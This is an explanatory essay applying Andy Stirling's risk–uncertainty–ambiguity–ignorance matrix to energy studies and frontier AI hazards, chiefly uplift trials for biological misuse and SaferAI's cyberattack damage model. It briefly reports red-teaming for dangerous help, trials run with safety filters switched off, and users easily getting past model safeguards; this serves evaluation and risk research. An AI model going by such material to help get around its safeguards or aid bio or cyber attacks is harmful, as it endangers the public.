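# Frontier AI hazards sorted by risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

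## Four kinds of incomplete knowledge and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models on very large amounts of text, code and other data, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because one model can do so many things, researchers connect it with many different hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI systems might act against their operators' intentions in ways that the operators cannot correct, which researchers call loss of control. People disagree about whether some other effects are harmful, and there may be failures that nobody has thought of yet.

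Regulators mostly describe this mixture in terms of risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate how likely each one is. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that certain AI technologies do not pose risks in this sense, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of what might go wrong. That may well be right, but harms can be incalculable for several different reasons. A regulator who lacks accident statistics can sometimes collect them, but they will not help if critics reject the regulator's definition of an accident.

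Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, has spent much of his career distinguishing these predicaments. His main tool is a two-by-two matrix, which he published in "Keep it complex", a 2010 comment piece in *Nature*. He developed it through work on energy, chemicals and genetically modified crops. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) mentions AI only in passing, as one of several fast-moving fields that are hard to predict.

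### The matrix

A conventional risk assessment needs two inputs. The assessor lists the things that might happen and measures how bad each would be, then gives each one a probability. If outcome 1 does harm *h*₁ with probability *p*₁, and so on through *n* outcomes, then

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1h_1 + p_2h_2 + \dots + p_nh_n$$

Stirling's matrix has two axes, knowledge about possibilities and knowledge about probabilities. He classes each kind of knowledge as "unproblematic" or "problematic", which gives four conditions. The table shows them with the methods he assigned to each.

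| | Possibilities unproblematic | Possibilities problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities unproblematic** | **Risk:** risk assessment, optimising models, expert consensus, cost–benefit analysis, aggregated beliefs | **Ambiguity:** interactive modelling, participatory deliberation, focus and dissensus groups, multi-criteria mapping, Q-method, repertory grid |
| **Probabilities problematic** | **Uncertainty:** interval analysis, scenario methods, sensitivity testing, decision rules, evaluative judgement | **Ignorance:** monitoring and surveillance, reversibility, flexibility, adaptability, resilience, robustness, diversity |

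Under risk, the assessor knows every possible outcome and its probability. The idea comes from the economist Frank Knight, who pointed out in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that a business with this knowledge need not foresee single events, because over many ventures its losses become a fixed cost. In a later chapter (Econlib online edition), he kept the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows the distribution of outcomes, whether from calculation or past statistics. *Towards Innovation Democracy?* (Stirling, 2014) gives urban transport as a present-day example of risk, since incidents are frequent and conditions change slowly. A city with thousands of recorded crashes a year can forecast next year's total fairly well without knowing who will crash.

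Under uncertainty in the strict sense, we know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Engineers knew what a reactor meltdown was long before Chernobyl. Stirling recalls in *Politics in the language of uncertainty* that the models behind nuclear regulation put a large release of radioactivity from a given reactor at less than once in 1,000,000 years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the actual record was worse than one in 4,000 reactor-years, about 250 times the modelled rate. Because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, it may be fairer to count two accidents than four, which would halve the observed rate but still leave it more than a hundred times the modelled one. With so few events, the observed rate depends heavily on how one counts them, so it can't supply a reliable probability.

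Ambiguity affects the *h*s and also how people divide the world into outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, compared eight attempts to price the damage done by hydropower. Economists working on Britain counted effects on health and global warming, while those working on Norway counted forests, fish, recreation, nature conservation, the regional economy and reindeer herding. Measuring the rivers better would not settle which list is right.

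Ignorance means that nobody knows every possible outcome. Stirling's examples include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody had considered that they might destroy the ozone layer, so regulators had not estimated the probability. He adds that surprises can also be pleasant, as with the laser, which for a long time had no use.

Stirling uses the old word "incertitude" for all four conditions together, because "uncertainty" has a very broad meaning in ordinary speech.

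The methods in the table follow from these definitions. Under risk, expert consensus and cost–benefit analysis reduce many judgements to one number, which is sensible when there is one number to find. Under uncertainty, an analyst can carry upper and lower bounds through the whole calculation (interval analysis), rerun it with different assumptions (sensitivity testing), or apply a decision rule that works without probabilities. The entries under ambiguity are ways to make a disagreement explicit. In the Q-method, for instance, people sort statements by how far they agree with them, and the researcher looks for shared patterns in the sorting. Under ignorance, the table lists hardly any methods of analysis and mostly properties of a policy, such as continued monitoring, reversible decisions and not staking everything on one option.

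Stirling maintains that the methods outside the risk cell are no less systematic or scientific than risk assessment. This is plainly true of interval analysis, but it needs a caveat for the methods used under ambiguity, because the results of a deliberation depend on who takes part.

### The 63 energy studies

In "Keep it complex", Stirling argued against single answers with one chart of results from 63 studies of the external costs of electricity, such as damage to health and the environment, which its price leaves out. The results for a single fuel differ by orders of magnitude, but a minister usually sees one study at a time, with a range that looks narrow enough to act on. The number of estimates for each fuel matches the survey by Sundqvist and Soderholm, so the data are very probably theirs.

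Two of the individual studies in their survey estimated the external cost of German nuclear power. In 1988 Hohmeyer put it at between 7.17 and 14.89 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A few years later Friedrich and co-workers put it at between 0.03 and 0.56 cents. The bottom of Hohmeyer's range is almost thirteen times the top of Friedrich's, and a reader of either study alone would not have known this. Much of the difference may lie in method. Hohmeyer worked from the top down, dividing a whole country's damage totals among their sources, a method that misses local conditions. Friedrich worked from the bottom up, following a plant's emissions to the people they reach, a method that tends to leave out whatever lacks data.

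After two more decades of research, *The hidden costs of energy and mobility* (Sovacool, Kim and Yang, 2021) gathered 83 studies of electricity and found that estimates still varied about as widely. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for six sources of electricity, with the median in brackets, in US cents per kilowatt-hour (at 1998 prices in the older survey and 2018 prices in the newer).

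| | Sundqvist and Soderholm | Sovacool and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.004 to 67.72 (6.38) | 0.019 to 157.89 (8.10) |
| Oil | 0.03 to 39.93 (9.11) | 0.61 to 27.22 (6.64) |
| Gas | 0.003 to 13.22 (2.62) | 0.07 to 13.57 (2.95) |
| Nuclear | 0.0003 to 64.45 (0.81) | 0.002 to 54.05 (0.38) |
| Hydro | 0 to 26.26 (0.32) | −0.51 to 21.22 (0.13) |
| Wind | 0 to 0.88 (0.32) | 0.007 to 42.10 (0.20) |

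In the older survey, the highest figure for coal is about 17,000 times the lowest, and for nuclear power the ratio is above 200,000. The figure for wind might have seemed settled in 2002, when all 18 estimates were below one cent, but the later collection runs up to 42 cents. A single outlier could explain that, and the median barely moved, but the wider range is still a reason not to treat agreement among a few studies as knowledge.

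The chart does not prove quite as much as Stirling wants it to, though. Not every study in the set had a narrow range. In 1982, Schuman and Cavanagh put the damage from American coal anywhere between 0.06 and 44.07 cents. Some of the spread is also legitimate, because a dirty plant near a city does more damage than a clean one in a desert. Sundqvist and Soderholm still drew a tentative ranking from the estimates, with coal and oil at the high end and solar, wind and hydropower at the low end. Sundqvist found that the ranking held after correcting for method, national income and how much of the fuel cycle each study covered. The medians that Sovacool and colleagues report fit the same ranking, although the two collections cover some of the same years and are not independent evidence. A government that only has to choose between coal and wind may not need to know the size of the damage, but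 one that wants to set a tax equal to the damage does, and it cannot get that figure from these studies.

### Plural and conditional advice

Stirling recommends that experts give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several defensible answers and the assumptions that lead to each. On German nuclear power, an adviser would report both ranges and say which method produced each and what that method leaves out. The adviser would not average Hohmeyer's and Friedrich's results, because that would give a figure of several cents that neither of them believed.

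Stirling tested the idea in Britain in 1998 and 1999 with Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, during a bitter dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. They asked twelve people from government, universities, industry and public-interest groups to appraise ways of growing oilseed rape. Everyone scored the same six options, which ranged from organic farming to three regimes for GM crops, and participants added 18 options of their own. They also chose their own criteria, 117 in all, and gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. Stirling and Mayer kept the rankings separate and looked at where they differed. Most of the disagreement came from what people thought the appraisal should include. Technical doubts and the weights people put on their criteria explained less of it than one might expect. Across a wide range of views, organic farming did better than the GM options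 on environmental grounds. The twelve specialists did not represent the public, and a different group might have produced different results, but a single averaged ranking would have hidden both the source of the disagreement and the agreement about organic farming.

Plural advice may help people who profit from doubt. Tobacco is the standard example, and Stirling includes it among many cases in which interested parties used uncertainty for their own ends. He answers that single numbers are just as open to capture, because whoever has the most influence chooses the assumptions behind them. That is fair, but plural advice still needs a standard for which answers are defensible, or it would have to include every answer anyone offers.

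### Three questions for placing a claim

Stirling's definitions can be turned into a short test. It works best on a specific claim, such as "this reactor will melt down less than once in a million years", and badly on a whole technology.

1. **Do informed people agree on what could happen?** They may fail to agree for two reasons. If they have competing lists, the trouble is ambiguity. If they suspect that every list is missing something, it is ignorance.
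2. **Does a frequency or a tested model stand behind the probability?** If neither does, the claim falls under uncertainty, however many decimal places it has. Bayesians hold that every unknown can have a probability, as a degree of belief, but the question here is what supports the number. The model has to have passed a test on cases like the one at hand, and the reactor models had no such record.
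3. **Would a competent critic frame the question differently?** If so, there is ambiguity even where the frequencies are excellent. "Competent" matters. The critic has to accept the same data and still have a reason to count something else.

European meat inspection involves more than one kind of incomplete knowledge. Inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella* that cause food poisoning. The outcome is clear and there is good data on its frequency, so the claim that a batch is safe from those bacteria falls under risk. A critic who cares about how the animals lived would ask a different question. Neither the inspectors nor the critic would have caught BSE, or "mad cow disease", whose infectious agent is not a bacterium and whose spread to people surprised regulators. Fry suggests that the BSE scandal may help explain why regulators adopted the risk-based approach to meat, which would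 mean they responded to a case of ignorance with a tool for risk.

Ignorance is the hardest of the four to test for, because nobody can inspect a list of possible outcomes for the ones it omits. There are only indirect signs, such as novelty and how much effort people have put into looking for harm. Stirling advises anyone who cites a lack of evidence of harm to ask first how visible such evidence would be and how hard anyone has searched for it. Chemical regulators also use proxies such as persistence and mobility, reasoning that a substance that lasts for decades and spreads widely has more chances to have unexpected effects.

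Other fields use some of these terms differently. Economists often use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls "uncertainty". Their classic case is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, where a player knows that the balls are black or yellow but not in what proportion. Nobody disputes what a yellow ball is, so Stirling would not call this ambiguity. Some medical writers use the word as economists do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that Han uses "ambiguity" in clinical decisions for doubt about the probabilities. Other schemes have no category for ambiguity. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, has only risk, strict uncertainty and ignorance.

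### Two objections

That three-part scheme suggests a logical problem with the matrix. In the formula for expected harm, *p*₁ is the probability of outcome 1, so *p*₁ is undefined if people have not settled what outcome 1 is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, likewise calls the uncertainty of a badly defined question "literally unquantifiable". If this is right, the two axes are not independent, and the cell that combines good probabilities with problematic possibilities is empty.

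The best reply starts from Stirling's remark that ambiguity can apply even to outcomes that have already occurred. Suppose two people argue about whether flying is safer than driving, one counting risk per kilometre and the other per journey. Flying is much safer per kilometre, but the margin is smaller per journey because much of the danger of a flight comes at take-off and landing. Each person has a well-defined outcome and a sound frequency, but they don't share the same outcome, so the cell is not empty.

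This reply justifies the cell but makes the grid less consistent. "Problematic" now means *disputed* in the top row and *unknown* in the bottom row, so the horizontal axis no longer measures one thing. The grid also has no suitable cell for a hazard whose outcomes everyone can name, but whose meaning people dispute and whose probability nobody can support. Its position on the axes puts it under ignorance, yet nothing about it is unforeseen. It is more accurate to call it both ambiguous and uncertain, which the three questions allow but a grid with one cell per hazard does not.

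The other objection is that real hazards don't fit into one cell. In nuclear power, the failure rates of valves are well documented, there is no agreed frequency for meltdowns, and the burden of waste on people thousands of years from now is as much a moral question as a technical one. Within a few pages, Stirling classes endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, as a case of ignorance in their early history and as a case of uncertainty for regulators since.

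Stirling concedes the point. He calls the four conditions "ideal-typical", says that they typically occur together, and describes the scheme as a heuristic and "not a taxonomy". This is a good answer unless it is used to justify placing every hazard partly in every cell, which would tell readers nothing. A useful placement includes the specific claim, the date, and the evidence that would move the claim to another cell. For example, the claim that CFCs were harmless to the atmosphere rested on ignorance until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorine from the gases could destroy ozone. After that, scientists had a specific outcome and a mechanism to study, and argued about how much ozone would be lost and how fast.

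## How much AI helps people with biological misuse

Of the hazards associated with frontier AI, biological misuse may best fit the strict definition of risk, because researchers can measure part of it in laboratory experiments. The fear is that a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus by guiding them through work that normally takes years to learn. Researchers call the model's contribution uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. A chatbot that explains a technique therefore provides no uplift if a free video explains it just as well.

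For a while, developers could argue without measuring uplift that a model which knew less than human experts on written biology tests, called benchmarks, could not add much to the danger. That argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic saw its Claude models go from below the experts to well above them on a similar test within a year. By August 2026 the benchmarks had lost much of their use even for comparing models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains come mostly from the difficult ones. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score was that a model was safe, because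 written tests don't measure practical laboratory skill.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt to measure how much AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

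A computer program randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The control group of 76 had only the internet, and the team blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on their devices. The control group's results estimate how the other group would have done without AI. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly between groups of this size, so a difference in results comes from either the AI or luck, and statistical tests help tell the two apart.

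Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus in the trial cannot replicate by itself. Before the work began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks as its main measure of success, so that it could not pick a more striking measure later. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

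| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

Dividing one success rate by the other gives what statisticians call a risk ratio. ("Risk" here is just the probability of an event, welcome or not, and has nothing to do with Stirling's use of the word.) For the core sequence it is

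$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. A ratio of 0.79 means that people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish, but too few people finished to conclude that AI held them back. One more finisher in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, to show how much chance could have affected the result. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 such trials. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times its level without AI.

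### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Researchers usually call an effect significant if luck alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For the core sequence the figure was about 76%, so the difference was far from significant. But a trial can miss a real effect, and this is likely when few people succeed. The team had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size nine times out of ten. In fact, hardly anybody finished. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate, a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) would have reached significance only 36% of the time. The trial would have missed even a tripling about one time in four.

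The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1% to 13%, far below the 40% the team had planned for.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and allows for some participants being better at laboratory work. For a typical task of this sort, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but a modest benefit still looks more likely than none.

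Other results are also consistent with a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The team also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step, and a group that is ahead at one step will probably still be ahead at the next.

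The results from the same 153 people therefore support "AI made no difference" if the measure is completing the core sequence, and "AI got people further" if the measure is progress. Completion matters because an attacker has to finish, but progress matters too because an attacker may have much longer than eight weeks. More data will not settle which measure to use, so there is a little ambiguity even in a careful measurement. The team also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, though before anyone knew which group this would help.

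A wide interval does not by itself turn risk into uncertainty. The team counted real successes, knows why its interval is wide, and could narrow it by recruiting more participants.

### Why the bench results fell short of the benchmarks

Models of the same generation helped a great deal with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others had AI as well. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to three and a half. The effect is large by either measure and very unlikely to be due to chance.

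Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 0.28, against 0.22 for experts and 0.05 for novices without AI. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, and they knew when they had AI.

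Two less prominent results help explain the gap between results on screen and results in the laboratory. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored about half as much as the models working alone (0.25 against 0.49). On a long virology design problem, novices with AI did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that problem, and suspect that this removed much of the advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky, but it fits the idea that much of the uplift comes from finding the right source.

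The usual explanation for the poor bench results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. The cell culture results don't support it, because the team had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make cell culture hard, yet more than half of the control group managed it without AI or a teacher.

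In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offered a different explanation, based on the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and no amount of manual skill would have rescued a wrong plan. Molecular cloning begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 participants in the AI group got this step right and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that the problem was poor manual skill. But many participants had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The 29 may have been the abler participants anyway, so 41% probably overestimates how often the rest would have succeeded with a workable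 plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, the disappointing result was partly due to the limits of models from one particular summer. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard at all, because they think basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. This is an informed judgement, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but they have no measured success rate to support it.

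### Smaller trials and newer models

Other trials add only limited evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task with bacteria to ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, against one of the five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the team counted four finishers with ChatGPT and three without, although the second attempts it describes would bring the control group only to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide any effect of AI.

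Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should abandon significance tests and concentrate on recording how AI helps or misleads people. Such records can reveal problems that a success rate would miss. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. But someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how much the model helps people, and a study of ten people is too small to measure that.

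Developers run their own trials, in which better-trained people work on paper. They publish the results in system cards, long reports on how they tested a model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a virology protocol trial and a second trial built around a catastrophic scenario, with PhD-level biologists as participants. The results given here come from *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario, the assessors found no plan that both benefited greatly from AI and seemed likely to succeed.

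People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of one critical failure can favor the older model, and the improvement with Mythos Preview is not much larger than that. Critical failures in a written protocol are also very different from failures in the lab, where an expert might correct some of them or make new ones.

For the models of late 2026, much of the public evidence concerns models working alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights tests in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcome of unpublished experiments, invents computational methods and carries out simulated laboratory work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Yet the company concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace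 the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that this conclusion rests mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and assess how good it is. The assessors found the model's strategic judgement and original ideas lacking. They may well be right, but red-teaming of this kind does not measure how many people succeed with the model's help.

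Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with such models. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing one as a future possibility. Money is part of the reason. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. But METR thinks it is harder to find people who can run such a trial than to fund it, and this one took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

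METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, to check what the benchmark scores mean. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. This schedule seems sensible for a model that a company can later withdraw or restrict. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights if the next trial shows that the model is dangerous.

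### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | With AI | Internet alone |
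|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. But their two figures imply that AI raises the success rate by only a third, which is close to the 1.42-fold estimate that Hong and colleagues later got by pooling the tasks. They misjudged novices much more than they misjudged the effect of AI. With only 17 virologists in the sample, this could easily be chance.

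Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their figure, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only to 0.2%, though the results had surprised most of them. Imagining a later trial with a fivefold uplift, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, raised the median only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Such a small rise is reasonable if much of the danger comes from accidents, or from people who don't need AI's help.

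Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey of 46 experts, also found a median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. That median rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that models gained several abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which a fivefold increase in real success in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. Different people answered different questions, so neither group was necessarily mistaken, but the record of past outbreaks cannot show which multiplier is closer to the truth.

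The forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad advice had spoiled the participants' plans, and might give higher ones now.

### From finishing a task to causing harm

If *a* people attempt an attack in a given year, each with a probability *s* of succeeding, and a successful attack does harm *h* on average, the expected harm is *a* × *s* × *h*. Some analysts of cyberattacks do try to calculate this sort of product. The trials provide evidence about only part of *s*.

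Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and let people practise the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps together and avoid notice, all of which lowers *s*, but may also have more time and determination than a student paid by the hour. The models in the trial had no filters, whereas in August 2026 Anthropic was still diverting requests about virology and toxicology from Fable 5 to another model. It is unclear how much such safeguards help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Nobody has measured the net effect of these factors, and a 1.42-fold increase means little unless the baseline is known.

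It is also unknown whether AI helps experts more than novices with lab work, because no published trial has tested it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which would help them get more out of the same model. But experts also have less to learn. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, since experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Such a trial would still be very valuable. If experts gain first, the danger will appear in novices last, and a reassuring result from undergraduates would be weak evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill.

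The evidence on *a* is mostly anecdotal. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These are the cases that one company noticed and considered worrying. We can't tell from them what the scientists intended, or how many people asked similar questions of unmonitored models. The number of cases may also depend on *s*, because people who would never have tried something difficult may try it once a chatbot makes it look easy.

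The measured link is narrow. The claim that mid-2025 models raised novices' success on a typical task of this kind by less than about threefold, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, belongs under risk because people agree on what counted as success and the figure rests on 153 cases. The same claim about the models of late 2026 falls under uncertainty, because the only frequencies come from models that made mistakes the new ones no longer make. Repeating the trial would cost about $2 million and would move the claim back under risk, at least until the next few releases. A trial with experts could also bring the question of who gains most under risk.

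The number of attempts and the severity of an attack are matters of uncertainty rather than ignorance, because people can describe the outcome. This uncertainty is harder to reduce because no trial can recruit a representative sample of would-be attackers, and the historical cases are few and unlike each other. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to spread anthrax in the early 1990s killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher had acted alone in sending them.

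## From hacking ability to expected damage

Biological attacks are so rare that analysts have to guess most of the terms in an estimate of the damage, but cyberattacks happen every day. Criminals steal data, knock websites offline and lock companies out of their own files until someone pays (ransomware). By one estimate, cyberattacks cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If any hazard from frontier AI counts as risk in the strict sense, it should be cyberattacks, because analysts can start with attacks that have already happened and ask how much AI changes them.

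SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

AI companies typically test what a model can do and add certain safeguards if it passes a certain level. Murray and colleagues began by objecting that this measures a source of harm but not the harm itself. A company that has not estimated the damage cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. Testing abilities one at a time also misses combinations that are more dangerous than their parts, and it doesn't account for the attackers and victims. Skill at finding software flaws does more damage if ten thousand criminals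 use it than if ten do, and less if companies fix their flaws quickly.

Murray and colleagues would like AI to be regulated more like aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. If the expected damage from AI were estimated in dollars, a regulator could set a similar limit for it. Such an estimate is also easier to prove wrong than a statement that a model "significantly" increases the danger. If it implies a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage barely changes, the forecasters will have to explain the difference.

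### From a benchmark score to dollars

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that people can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world without useful AI, which is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
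6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the total.

Every scenario has the same four factors:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

This is the *a* × *s* × *h* of the biological case, with the number of attempts split in two.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the analyst estimates each step's chance of working, assuming the earlier ones worked, and multiplies these chances together. Small improvements in every step can therefore raise the overall chance considerably. An attack with ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds about 35% of the time,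 but if AI raises every step to 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

The baseline figures come mostly from the two or three years before the study, when, SaferAI assumes, AI was little help to attackers. The indicators are two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when the top models completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could reliably complete every task in both.

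The table shows the nine scenarios and how the expected damage changed between the baseline and the AI of 2025.

| Scenario | Attackers | Change with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive emails) | Amateurs | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Low-skilled criminals | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Low-skilled criminals | Rise |
| Knocking services offline | Mid-level groups | Rise |
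| Ransomware against small companies | Mid-level groups | Rise |
| Ransomware against large companies | Mid-level groups | Fall |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Highly skilled groups | Rise |
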